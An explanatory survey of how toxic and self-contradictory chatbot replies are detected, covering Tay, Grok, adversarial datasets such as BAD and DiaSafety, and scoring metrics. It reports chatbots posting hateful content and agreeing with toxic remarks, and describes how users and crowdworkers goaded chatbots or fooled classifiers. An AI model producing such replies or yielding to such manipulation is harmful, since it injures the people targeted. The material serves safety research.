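# Detecting Toxic and Self-Contradictory Replies in Open-Domain Chatbots

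## What are toxic and self-contradictory replies, and how is a detector scored?

An open-domain chatbot, also called a "chit-chat" model or social bot, is a dialogue system that talks with people about any subject, rather than one built for a fixed task such as booking flights. As Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues explained in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021), many of these chatbots learned to converse from very large collections of online conversation, from sites such as Twitter and Reddit, and picked up insults and prejudices from them. They also contradict what they wrote a few turns earlier. Researchers have built detectors for both faults. A detector is any system that labels a chatbot's replies as faulty or sound. A reply is one turn by the chatbot, and its context is every earlier turn in the conversation, by either the user or the chatbot.

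### Toxic replies

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that anyone could message on Twitter, Kik or GroupMe. Microsoft shut it down about 16 hours later. By then Tay had tweeted that "Hitler was right" and that feminists "should all die and burn in hell", as CNN (2016) reported. Tay copied some of its output directly from users, posting whatever they had written when they told it to "repeat after me". Other users tricked it into agreeing with hateful statements. Microsoft called this a coordinated attack.

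Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, had a similar episode on July 8, 2025. When a user asked which twentieth-century figure would be best suited to deal with a supposed problem of anti-white hatred, Grok replied, "Adolf Hitler, no question". In other posts, it made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, linked the posts to new instructions that xAI had given the bot over the preceding holiday weekend, including one to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI blamed a separate update on July 7, which reinstated discarded instructions for 16 hours. According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), one of those instructions was to reflect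 the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, so hateful threads drew hateful replies.

xAI deleted posts and announced that it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", in the words that Burke (2025), in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*, quoted. A ban of that kind needs a detector, since something has to read each draft and recognise the hate speech in it. Nor was July 2025 the last such lapse: IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) describes another from August 2026.

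A toxic reply is offensive or otherwise harmful to people. Datasets often label it "unsafe". Dinan and colleagues, who use "offensive content" as an umbrella term for toxicity, hate speech and abusive language, acknowledge that the judgement is ultimately subjective. One of their examples is a chatbot that read out a news article announcing that "Santa Claus is definitely dead", which is harmless to most adults but unsuitable for a small child. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, recorded some of this disagreement in their labels. They asked workers who marked a chatbot's reply as unsafe to estimate how much of the population would agree: almost nobody, under 10%, under half, or more than half.

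Tay's tweets were offensive even without context. Dinan and colleagues call this the "instigator (Tay) effect", in which the chatbot itself generates harmful content. They also describe a "yea-sayer" chatbot, which agrees with something harmful that the user wrote, such as by replying "I agree with you!" to a hateful statement, or otherwise answers it badly. The third type, an "impostor", gives unsafe advice in situations where a mistake can injure someone. In their example, a voice assistant's muddled answer left a person on a strong painkiller believing it was fine to drink alcohol until ten in the evening.

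### Self-contradictory replies

Self-contradiction is usually less harmful than toxicity but more puzzling. Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) give an example in *I like fish, especially dolphins*. A chatbot says, "I am a stay at home mom." When the user asks how many kids it has, it replies, "I don't have any kids yet, but I plan on getting married soon." The example comes from DECODE, a collection of contradictory dialogues that they assembled to train and test detectors. In their view, such contradictions are jarring, disrupt the conversation and make users trust the chatbot less.

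A self-contradiction is a reply that cannot be true together with something the same speaker said earlier, or says in the same reply. Nie and colleagues formalized the task of detecting one. The detector takes a list of utterances *u*₀, *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ and outputs a label *y*, which is 1 if the last utterance contradicts information earlier in the dialogue and 0 if it does not. Preferably, it also returns the positions of the conflicting earlier utterances so that a person can check the label. As written, this definition would also cover a chatbot that contradicts its user, but for their dataset they collected dialogues in which speakers contradict themselves.

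Several similar faults are easy to confuse with self-contradiction. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) labels them separately in a scheme for annotating chatbot conversations turn by turn. Suppose a chatbot has written that it grew up in Oslo.

- If it later writes "I have never been to Norway", that is a self-contradiction.
- "Oslo is the capital of Sweden" is a factual error. It clashes with the world, and a detector needs outside knowledge to catch it.
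- If the user has mentioned being vegetarian and the chatbot asks how they like their steak cooked, the chatbot has contradicted or misremembered the user, which Finch and colleagues label "partner contradiction".

Self-contradiction is different from factual error, as the example of the mother without children shows. The chatbot's opening statement was already false, because a chatbot cannot be a stay-at-home mother. A contradiction detector can ignore that error, since it only has to determine whether the two statements can both be true.

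An honest change of mind is harder to classify. *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues* (2024) counts "changes in attitude" as self-contradiction, alongside conflicts of fact. Yet "I used to find jazz dull, but you have talked me round" is consistent with an earlier complaint about jazz, because the speaker held the two attitudes at different times and the reply acknowledges the change. Without that acknowledgement, the same enthusiasm reads as a contradiction. Facts can also change between turns, so a speaker who plans a walk in one turn and has returned from it in a later one has not contradicted themselves.

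The boundary of self-contradiction is also unclear when a reply changes only the emphasis of an earlier claim. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates synthetic test conversations for language models that assess replies, plants self-contradiction among other faults. Its specification includes subtle cases, such as a "primary factor" that becomes "one of several factors" some turns later. The two phrases are strictly compatible, since a primary factor can be one of several, but a reader who took the first claim seriously would still feel misled. Detectors that score well on direct reversals may therefore face a rather different task with such cases.

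The two contradictory statements can also appear in the same reply. *CDConv* (2022), a Chinese benchmark for contradiction detection, is based on a manual inspection of 200 conversations between people and two chatbots. Its categories include replies that contradict themselves, confuse the two speakers, or contradict the dialogue history. Chatbots seem more likely than people to contradict themselves within a single reply. In *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems* (2024), several chatbots repeatedly produced such replies, while a random sample of 200 contradictions that people had written for DECODE contained none.

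Toxicity and self-contradiction thus pose different problems for a detector. Offensive wording is often visible in the reply alone, as in Tay's tweets, although the yea-sayer cases depend on the preceding turn. A contradiction always involves two statements. Nothing is wrong with "I don't have any kids yet" by itself, so the detector must also find the statement it conflicts with. This search grows with the conversation. A chatbot that has taken 15 turns has produced 105 pairs of its own replies, any one of which might conflict.

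### From text to a verdict

Most detectors built between 2019 and 2024 were fine-tuned classifiers. To make one, developers start with a general text model that has already been trained on a large body of text, for instance to predict hidden words. They then train it further on examples that people have labelled, such as replies marked safe or unsafe. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct labels more probable.

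The finished classifier takes a reply, alone or with its context, and outputs a probability. A toxicity classifier might output 0.62, the estimated probability that the reply is unsafe. The developer sets a threshold for flagging replies. The detector would flag this reply at a threshold of 0.5, the default that Nie and colleagues used for contradictions, but not at 0.7. A lower threshold catches more faults but also flags more sound replies. According to Xu and colleagues, flagging too many safe utterances in a live chatbot makes the conversation worse, while missing unsafe ones lets toxic language in.

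For contradictions, researchers borrowed a task that already existed. Natural language inference, or NLI, is the task of deciding how one text bears on another, and it has three labels. Take "I have two dogs" as the first text:

| Second text | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I have pets." | Entailment | If the first text is true, the second must be true as well. |
| "I have never kept an animal." | Contradiction | The two cannot both be true. |
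| "I live near a park." | Neutral | The first text does not settle the matter. |

An NLI model becomes a contradiction detector when the first text is something the chatbot wrote earlier and the second is its new reply. Entailment and neutral are then equally harmless, so Nie and colleagues merged them into one "non-contradiction" label and trained their models to choose between the two remaining labels. The task still requires some everyday knowledge. A reader can see that "stay at home mom" conflicts with having no kids only by knowing what the phrase implies.

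### Scoring a detector

To score a detector, researchers run it on replies that people have already labelled and count how often the two agree. Here is an invented example with 100 replies, of which 10 are faulty:

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reply | 8 (true positives, TP) | 2 (false negatives, FN) | 10 |
| Sound reply | 6 (false positives, FP) | 84 (true negatives, TN) | 90 |
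| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

All the usual scores come from these four counts.

| Score | What it measures | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged replies that are faulty | TP / (TP + FP) | 8 / 14 = 57% |
| Recall | Share of faulty replies that the detector flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 8 / 10 = 80% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 67% |
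| False-alarm rate | Share of sound replies that the detector flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 6 / 90 = 6.7% |
| Accuracy | Share of all replies with the right verdict | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 92 / 100 = 92% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. If a detector raised only one flag in this example and that flag was correct, its precision would be 100% and its recall 10%. The ordinary average of those is 55%, but F1 is only 18%. Precision is also easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate, since both concern the six wrongly flagged replies. The false-alarm rate is their share of the 90 sound replies, about 7%, while precision depends on their share of the 14 flags, which is 43%, a large share for someone who has to act on the flags.

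Each of these scores applies to a single threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC, the area under the "receiver operating characteristic" curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen faulty reply a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Recall is calculated only from faulty replies and the false-alarm rate only from sound ones, so the AUC does not depend on how common faults are. For the same reason, an operator cannot tell from the AUC how many of the flags are mistakes.

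Accuracy is the most familiar score and the most misleading one here. In the invented example, a detector that never flags anything would catch no faults but still score 90%, because it would be right about the 90 sound replies. That is only two points below the real detector. The problem gets worse as the base rate, the share of all replies that are faulty, falls, and base rates are low in ordinary conversation. Finch and colleagues had students hold 400 conversations with four chatbots and found almost no offensive replies, though they cautioned that their users were cooperative and that provocation brings out far more. Self-contradictions, contradictions of the user and needless repetitions turned up in about 5% of replies overall. The inspection behind *CDConv* found roughly one contradiction per conversation of about 30 turns.

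Many researchers avoid the problem by using a balanced test set, in which half the examples are faulty regardless of how common faults are in real use. A detector that flags nothing then scores 50%, and accuracy becomes informative again, but only about performance when half of all replies are faulty. Nie and colleagues also tested their detectors on the unbalanced conversations from which they had drawn one of their balanced sets. Only 381 of the 8,933 utterances were contradictions, so a detector that flagged nothing would have been 95.73% accurate. They reported precision, recall, F1 and AUC instead of accuracy.

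Finch, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, show that high accuracy can hide poor detection of contradictions. They ran a classifier trained on DECODE over 1,634 chatbot replies from the student conversations. Its accuracy on self-contradictions was 86.6%, but a round of human annotation had marked only 101 of the replies as self-contradictory, so flagging nothing would have scored about 94% against those labels. The classifier's F1 was 92.6% for replies without contradictions and 31.1% for contradictions.

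## How are classifiers trained to flag toxic replies?

A fine-tuned classifier learns to recognize toxicity from labelled examples, so it matters who wrote those examples and to whom. Early toxicity classifiers learned from comments that people had posted to one another on websites. In 2019 researchers at Facebook AI Research added short chat messages, including many that people had written to get past a classifier. In 2020 they added recorded conversations between people and chatbots.

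### Wikipedia Toxic Comments

Every Wikipedia article has a talk page, where editors discuss changes and sometimes insult each other. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) collected 63 million talk-page comments from the English edition and paid online crowdworkers to review 115,737 of them. At least ten workers judged whether each of these comments contained a personal attack or harassment, and the majority answer became its label.

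Workers found attacks in only 0.9% of the 37,611 comments that Wulczyn and colleagues drew at random, which would have left a classifier with about 340 examples to learn from. They therefore took the other 78,126 comments from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, choosing comments from around the time of the block. Attacks made up 16.9% of that sample and 11.7% of the two samples combined. All the later collections described below also contain a far higher share of toxic text than ordinary conversation does, because random sampling would yield too few toxic examples.

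The classifier that Wulczyn and colleagues trained on these labels counted short sequences of characters instead of whole words, which they suspected handles creatively spelled insults better. On a test set drawn half from each sample, its AUC was 0.972, compared with 0.955 for the pooled judgement of three crowdworkers tested against the verdict of ten others. The result was less impressive on randomly drawn comments, where precision and recall were both 63% at the threshold they chose to balance false positives and false negatives. The classifier flagged only 0.34% of the comments that weren't attacks, but because fewer than one comment in a hundred was an attack, 37% of its flags were wrong.

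Chatbot researchers used a later version of the collection, usually called Wikipedia Toxic Comments. It has about 150,000 comments and comes from a 2018 competition on the data-science site Kaggle. Its labels distinguish threats, insults, obscenity and several other kinds of toxicity. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau et al., 2019) merged these labels into one "offensive" class, which covers about 10% of the comments, and trained two classifiers to recognise it.

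The simpler one, fastText, averages numerical representations of the words in a comment and ignores their order. Its F1 on offensive comments was 71.4%. The other was built on BERT, a language model from Google. BERT is a Transformer, a neural network that interprets each word using all the others in the text. The classifier adds a final layer that uses BERT's representation of the comment to label it safe or offensive. The BERT classifier's F1 on offensive comments was 83.4%. Some earlier work had reported a weighted F1, which averages the F1 of the safe and offensive classes in proportion to their size. By that measure, fastText scored 94.8% and the BERT classifier 96.7%, a difference of about two points instead of 12.

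### Build it, break it, fix it

Not all chatbot users behave like Wikipedia editors, and some will look for offensive messages that a classifier misses. Dinan and colleagues collected training data by asking crowdworkers to write messages that they considered offensive but that the BERT classifier would label safe. A message counted as offensive if it was not "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". Workers could earn up to five points in a session, with two attempts at each point, and saw the classifier's label after every attempt.

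Workers averaged 4.56 points out of five against the classifier trained only on Wikipedia comments. Dinan and colleagues collected 1,000 of the successful messages, retrained the classifier on them together with the Wikipedia data, and had workers attack the new version. After three rounds they had 3,000 adversarial messages, and the average score had fallen to 2.56 and then 1.6. These falling scores are better evidence of progress than results on a fixed test set would be, because workers could adapt their tactics to each new classifier.

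For comparison, other crowdworkers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without having to fool a classifier. Of these "standard" messages, 18.2% contained a word from a list of obscenities, compared with 2.6% of the adversarial messages in the first round and 1.2% in the third. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of standard messages and 9.8% of third-round messages. Workers trying to fool the classifier also used figures of speech such as "snakes hiding in the grass", which can insult a group of people without containing an offensive word.

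Dinan and colleagues turned each collection into a classification task by mixing every offensive message with nine safe ones from ConvAI2, a set of chats in which pairs of people get to know each other. A classifier trained on the standard messages and the Wikipedia comments scored an F1 of 88.0% on new standard messages but only 41.8% on the adversarial ones. It detected 58% of the offensive messages from the first adversarial round, 20% from the second and 8% from the third. Training on all three adversarial rounds instead raised F1 to 67.6% on the adversarial messages and gave 83.7% on the standard ones.

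Retraining the classifier to resist attacks also made it more likely to flag text in general, and somewhat less accurate on the Wikipedia comments it started from. Its recall on those comments rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, but its precision dropped from 85.3% to 71.4%.

In a fourth round, workers saw the beginning of a ConvAI2 conversation and had to continue it with an offensive message. Their average score rose back to 2.89, even though they faced the best classifier so far, because they could now imply something offensive instead of writing it outright. Dinan and colleagues collected 3,000 of these messages and trained new classifiers on them. A BERT classifier that read only the last message scored 59.0%, and one that also read the conversation scored 66.4%. Context added only 3.7 points when the input didn't mark which part was history and which part was the message to judge. Context hurt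 fastText, which averages all the words together, lowering its F1 from 37.1% to 23.6%.

The collection contains 9,000 offensive messages in total. Xu and colleagues reused the data a year later and gave its size as 8,000 offensive examples plus 16,000 adversarial ones. Those figures differ from the original counts, perhaps because they include safe examples.

### Bot-Adversarial Dialogue

People wrote every message in the 2019 collection, including the ones that continued a conversation. A chatbot can be unsafe in ways that such messages rarely illustrate, for instance by cheerfully agreeing with a hateful remark. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, the published version of their 2020 *Recipes*, therefore asked crowdworkers to attack chatbots instead of classifiers. The resulting collection, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue or BAD, took shape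 as follows:

1. A crowdworker opened a conversation with a chatbot, and the two took turns until they had exchanged 14 messages. The worker's instructions were to converse naturally while trying to goad the chatbot into an unsafe reply.
2. The worker marked each reply as it arrived, estimating what share of the population would consider it unsafe. "Nearly 0%" counted as safe.
3. At least three other workers then went through the messages from both sides. They labelled each as hate speech, a personal attack, profanity, some other kind of offence, or none of these. To qualify, they had to pass a test covering all the categories.
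4. Xu and colleagues combined the votes. A chatbot's reply counted as unsafe if at least half of all its judges had marked it so, or if the worker in the conversation had estimated that half the population or more would object. A person's message counted as unsafe if at least half of the later judges agreed.

Xu and colleagues gave the person in the conversation enough weight to make a chatbot's reply count as unsafe even if every later judge disagreed, because someone taking part in a conversation is usually more engaged than someone reading it afterwards. This is reasonable, but the two kinds of judge sometimes responded differently. Partway through, Xu and colleagues rewrote the instructions to recommend open questions about sensitive topics instead of obvious profanity. According to their regression coefficients, the change roughly doubled the odds that workers marked a reply in their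 own conversation as unsafe, but raised the odds that a later judge would do so by only about a fifth. Either the later judges missed some unsafe replies, or workers trying to provoke such replies were inclined to see them.

The judges agreed moderately on what was safe and what was offensive. Xu and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Wulczyn and colleagues had reported 0.45 for personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. With labels this noisy, even an excellent classifier would fall well short of a perfect score. The judges were all English speakers in the United States, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a majority vote may miss offence to under-represented groups.

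BAD contains 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and chatbots wrote roughly a third of those. People and chatbots wrote about the same number of messages, so around a quarter of the chatbots' replies were offensive, compared with more than half of the people's messages. In 79% of the conversations, the worker got the chatbot to write at least one offensive reply.

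Offensive language was the most effective way to provoke offensive replies from the chatbots, which responded offensively to about a third of offensive messages and 12.9% of safe ones. Unsafe replies also became more likely as a conversation went on, which Xu and colleagues attributed to workers discovering the weak points of the particular chatbot they were talking to.

### Training on BAD

Xu and colleagues used the same general design as the 2019 BERT classifier but trained theirs differently. They first trained a Transformer to fill in hidden words in Reddit discussions, so that it learned patterns of informal online language. They then fine-tuned it on examples labeled safe or unsafe.

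Xu and colleagues built the classifier in two sizes. The 2020 preprint lists them as 256 million and 622 million parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), while the published paper lists exactly half as many, 128 million and 311 million. The lower figures look right, at least for the smaller model. The training command the team released specifies 12 layers, which at the specified width have about 85 million parameters in total, and the vocabulary adds some more.

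The same command draws training examples from four sources: the Wikipedia comments, the standard and adversarial messages of 2019, and BAD. It gives Wikipedia three times as much weight as each of the others. Every 60 seconds, the program pauses training to measure F1 for the unsafe class on a validation set, which is data it does not train on. It saves the version with the best score so far and stops after 30 checks in a row without improvement. Accuracy would be a poor measure because nine-tenths of the examples in the older sources are safe.

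The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, for the unsafe class on each collection's test set. "Adversarial" refers to the single messages from the first three rounds of 2019.

| Classifier | Wikipedia | Standard | Adversarial | BAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinan and colleagues' BERT classifier with context | 81.2 | 89.0 | 51.4 | 48.3 |
| Smaller Reddit model, no BAD data | 85.0 | 90.7 | 80.4 | 61.0 |
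| Larger Reddit model, no BAD data | 84.8 | 95.1 | 85.9 | 60.7 |
| Larger model, plus machine-labelled data | 83.1 | 94.8 | 80.0 | 61.5 |
| Larger model with BAD data, last message only | 83.3 | 93.5 | 81.9 | 78.3 |
| Larger model with BAD data and context | 83.3 | 93.6 | 83.9 | 80.8 |

When trained without BAD data, the Reddit models score between 80% and about 95% on the older collections but barely over 60% on BAD. Adding BAD data to the training set raises the BAD score by almost 20 points and lowers scores on the other tests by about two points or less.

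Xu and colleagues concluded that the adversarial way of collecting BAD mattered most, because a classifier that saw only the last message of each example still reached 78.3%. That result shows that context accounts for a small part of the gain. It is weaker evidence about adversarial collection, since every classifier in the table had also trained on the adversarial messages from 2019, and none of those without BAD data exceeded 61.5%. BAD also differs from the older data in that it includes text written by chatbots, people behave differently when provoking a chatbot than when fooling a classifier, and the judges followed a different procedure. The most likely explanation for most of the gain is that the training examples came from the same kind of conversation as the test.

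More than doubling the model's size raised F1 by about five points on both the standard and adversarial messages, but not on BAD, where F1 went from 61.0% to 60.7%. A larger model evidently could not make up for the lack of such conversations in the training data.

Pre-training seems to have mattered more. With the same three sources of labelled data, the smaller Reddit model beat the older BERT classifier by 13 points on BAD and by 29 on the adversarial messages. Xu and colleagues think the Reddit text was probably responsible, which is plausible because BERT had learned from books and Wikipedia articles. However, they did not train otherwise identical models on the two kinds of text.

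To get more training examples without paying people to label them, Xu and colleagues ran their best existing classifier over large amounts of unlabelled conversation, including Reddit threads. They then trained a new classifier on these machine-labelled examples, also called semi-supervised data, together with the human-labelled ones. F1 rose by less than a point on BAD and fell by about six points on the adversarial messages. This method would probably help little with toxicity that the first classifier misses, such as a sly insult, because the new classifier is trained on examples that wrongly label it safe.

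Context added 2.5 points on BAD, much less than the 7.4 points Dinan and colleagues found in their fourth round. Workers in that round had to get past a classifier that read single messages, so a disproportionate share of their messages were offensive only in context. BAD also contains many replies that are offensive on their own.

Xu and colleagues also varied how many messages the classifier received. On the validation set, F1 was 76.6% with the last message alone, 80.0% with the last two, 80.6% with the last four, and no higher with six. Giving a classifier a different number of messages than it was trained on lowered F1 far more than a short context did. The classifier trained on four messages scored 67.9% when given one, and the classifier trained on single messages scored 66.5% when given four. Anyone using a released classifier therefore has to give it the same number of messages it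 was trained on.

### Does the BAD score carry over to ordinary chat?

The 191 conversations in BAD's test set come from the same collection effort as the 5,080 in its training set and involve much the same chatbots. Xu and colleagues gathered BAD with ten systems, all variants of Facebook's BlenderBot except Microsoft's DialoGPT, which contributed about 2% of the chatbot replies. The 80.8% therefore mainly measures how well the classifier recognises new examples of attacks on BlenderBot. A chatbot with a different style could make unsafe remarks of a kind that hardly appears in BAD. As Xu and colleagues argue, BAD is still the closest of the four tests to real use, since it is the only one with conversations between people and chatbots.

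The score almost certainly covers crowdworkers' messages as well as chatbot replies. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 2,598 test examples for BAD, the same as the total number of messages in the 191 test conversations, and each example has a field identifying who wrote the labelled message. People wrote about two-thirds of the offensive messages in BAD as a whole, so the F1 for chatbot replies alone could be well above or below the overall figure.

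Toxicity is also far more common in the BAD test than in everyday use, with 944 of the 2,598 messages (36%) being offensive. Flagging every message would give a precision of 36% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 53.3%. The 2019 BERT classifier scored 48.3%, below this baseline, and the models trained without BAD data beat the baseline by only about eight points. On the older tests, where about a tenth of the examples are offensive, flagging everything would score around 18%. Scores of 80% and more on those tests are therefore a bigger achievement than the same scores on BAD.

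The high share of offensive messages in BAD also inflates precision. Suppose, for illustration, that the best classifier's precision and recall on BAD are both 80.8%. It would then catch 763 of the 944 offensive messages and wrongly flag 181 of the 1,654 safe ones, a false-alarm rate of 11%. If it had the same error rates on 10,000 messages from ordinary chat, of which 100 were offensive, it would catch 81 offensive messages and raise more than 1,000 false alarms, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct.

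The false-alarm rate depends on the conversation. Xu and colleagues used the classifier as a filter for BlenderBot, which changed the subject whenever the classifier flagged the user's message or the draft reply. When people were not trying to provoke it, the chatbot changed the subject in only 0.3% of its replies. The false-alarm rate in those conversations must therefore have been a small fraction of 11%, presumably because friendly talk about pets and hobbies contains far fewer borderline cases than BAD.

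The low intervention rate of 0.3% is not necessarily due to the BAD data, because the filter trained on machine-labelled data without BAD had the same rate. The smaller Reddit model intervened in 2.6% of replies and the 2019 classifier in 4.9%. The 0.3% rate also does not measure precision or recall, because it counts correct flags and false alarms together. If 1% of messages were toxic, a detector that caught four-fifths of them would flag at least 0.8% of all messages. So either fewer than 1% of messages in these friendly conversations were toxic, or the classifier missed more of them than its score on BAD would suggest.

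## Why do toxicity classifiers miss harm that depends on context?

Suppose a user greets a chatbot with "Good morning, what a beautiful day!" and the chatbot replies, "Yes, I agree." Another user writes a slur and adds that the people it refers to are all criminals, and the chatbot gives the same reply. Only the second reply is harmful, and it is an example of the "yea-sayer" fault that Dinan and colleagues described. A classifier that receives only the reply must give both the same score, so it will misclassify one of them at any threshold, however much data it has trained on.

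### DiaSafety

In *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021), Sun, Xu and colleagues presented DiaSafety, a dataset in which every unsafe reply resembles the second "Yes, I agree". The reply has to look safe by itself and become unsafe only in combination with the message it answers. Sun and colleagues distinguish six categories:

| Category | Example | Safe pairs | Unsafe pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
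| Offending User | The user calls the chatbot a troll, and it answers, "Aren't you?" | 643 | 878 |
| Risk Ignorance | The user asks whether suicide is the only way out, and the chatbot calls it a good option. | 1,000 | 940 |
| Unauthorized Expertise | A general chatbot answers a medical question as if it were a doctor. | 1,674 | 937 |
| Toxicity Agreement | The user praises someone for using violence, and the chatbot agrees. | 1,765 | 1,445 |
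| Biased Opinion | The user mentions flying over Cape Verde, and the chatbot bets that the people there are lazy. | 1,229 | 981 |
| Sensitive Topic Continuation | The user asks about a politician, and the chatbot gives its own opinion. | none | none |

The last category was left empty because people disagree so much about which topics are sensitive. The other five contain 11,492 pairs of one message and one reply.

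Most of the pairs are exchanges between people on Reddit, which Sun and colleagues found by searching for keywords and skipping friendly forums such as those about music and food. Others come from existing datasets, including online medical consultations, because advice that is fine from a doctor can be unsafe from a general chatbot. For the rest, they sent provocative messages to two chatbots, DialoGPT and BlenderBot, and recorded the replies. They then discarded any reply that Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, scored above 0.3.

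For three of the categories, crowdworkers labelled the pairs in two rounds. They first judged the reply alone, then judged only the replies that passed together with the message. Three workers judged each item, and the majority decided. Their agreement was 0.50 for Offending User, 0.36 for Biased Opinion and only 0.24 for Risk Ignorance, on a scale similar to the one on which BAD's judges reached 0.53. Classifiers labelled Unauthorized Expertise and Toxicity Agreement by detecting medical advice and expressions of agreement, respectively. Workers checked a sample of these labels and confirmed 92% and 93% of them, respectively.

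Sun and colleagues ran several existing detectors on the test set, including Perspective, a free toxicity-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues call it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in research in *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026). Perspective will close on December 31, 2026 (Perspective API, *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*), after which nobody will be able to repeat these measurements with it. The scores below are percentages, and the false-alarm rates are calculated from the reported recall on safe replies.

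| Detector | Input | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | reply | 5.3 | 2.3 | 9.9 |
| Perspective | reply | 6.3 | 3.3 | 11.5 |
| Detoxify | message and reply | 58.5 | 39.8 | 56.9 |
| Perspective | message and reply | 62.3 | 45.1 | 57.7 |
| Dinan and colleagues' 2019 classifier | message and reply | 55.9 | 37.3 | 55.9 |
| Xu and colleagues' BAD classifier | message and reply | 58.3 | 25.5 | 61.8 |
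| Detoxify, fine-tuned on DiaSafety | message and reply | 82.4 | 22.1 | 79.0 |
| Sun and colleagues' classifier | message and reply | 85.8 | 14.1 | 84.7 |

Detoxify and Perspective caught about one in 20 of the unsafe replies in DiaSafety when they received only the reply. Detoxify's score was bound to be low because Sun and colleagues had used it to filter the dataset. They hadn't used Perspective for filtering, but crowdworkers had also removed replies that looked unsafe on their own, so Perspective's low score mostly confirms that the remaining unsafe replies look safe without context.

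When the user's message was attached, Perspective's recall rose tenfold, but it also flagged 45% of the safe replies. It was probably reacting to toxic words in the message, regardless of the chatbot's reply. A detector that works this way would score a reply that objects to a slur much like one that agrees with it.

The BAD classifier, which was trained on conversations, was better at telling safe replies from unsafe ones. Even so, no existing detector beat the F1 of roughly 62% that would come from flagging every reply, given that about 45% of DiaSafety's pairs are unsafe. Sun and colleagues suspect that earlier training sets contain so many openly offensive replies that classifiers could do well on them while ignoring the context.

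Their own classifier is based on RoBERTa, a model in the same family as BERT, and its input is the message and the reply with a separator between them. It consists of five models, one for each category, and each outputs "safe", "unsafe" or "not applicable". If any of the five outputs "unsafe", the system flags the reply.

To measure how much context helped, Sun and colleagues also trained this system on replies alone. The test required it to recognise unsafe replies and name the right category. Its average F1 was 70.6% without context and 84.0% with it. Context added 22 points for Offending User, 18 for Risk Ignorance, 17 for Biased Opinion and 14 for Toxicity Agreement, but only about four for Unauthorized Expertise, where medical vocabulary makes the reply recognisable without context.

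A score of 70.6% is high for replies that are supposed to look harmless by themselves. The classifier evidently found patterns in them that people would not consider unsafe. In the Toxicity Agreement category, where it reached 80.9% without context, it may have learned that phrases like "I agree" usually come with an unsafe label. If so, it would also flag the friendly reply about the weather. Sun and colleagues labelled the two highest-scoring categories automatically, so the classifier may partly have relearned the labelling rules.

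Sun and colleagues then used Detoxify and their classifier to assess chatbots' replies to messages from DiaSafety. Only 3.7% of the replies from a medium-sized BlenderBot were unsafe by their wording alone. When the messages came from the Toxicity Agreement category, however, the classifier labelled 45.0% of BlenderBot's replies as endorsing something toxic. Sun and colleagues suggest that training BlenderBot to express empathy may have made it too agreeable.

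### How often does context change the label?

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, had found a much smaller effect of context. They asked two separate groups of crowdworkers to judge 250 randomly chosen comments from Wikipedia talk pages. One group read only the comment. The other also read the discussion's title and the preceding comment, but not the whole thread, because workers in a trial run tended to ignore the context when given more of it. The majority label differed between the groups for only 13 comments (5.2%).

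They also trained classifiers on 20,000 other comments, half of which workers had judged in context. Giving a classifier the preceding comment did not consistently help. BERT's AUC was 0.76 without it and 0.73 to 0.75 with it. Perspective's rose from 0.79 to 0.82, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that context is useless, because only 151 of the 10,000 comments judged in context were toxic. With a fifth of the comments held out for testing, each test had about 30 toxic ones.

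When toxicity is rare, a small share of all labels, such as this 5.2%, can be a large share of the toxic ones. Seven comments were toxic according to both groups, four only according to readers without context, and nine only according to readers with it. Readers without context therefore missed nine of the 16 comments that readers with context considered toxic. These numbers are tiny, and some of the differences are probably due to chance, since only three people in each group judged each comment.

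A year later, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with 10,000 comments from news sites. Context changed the majority label of 5.3% of them, almost the same share as before. This time it mostly made comments look milder. The proportion of raters who found a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of the comments and rose for 9.6%. One example is "Keep the hell out", which sounds hostile until the reader learns that the previous post asked for the title of a "'hell out' movie".

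Xenos and colleagues also found that giving Perspective the previous comment clearly reduced its errors on comments where context had shifted the share of raters objecting by at least 20 percentage points. These comments were too rare to affect the average across all 10,000, which is why context had not seemed to help.

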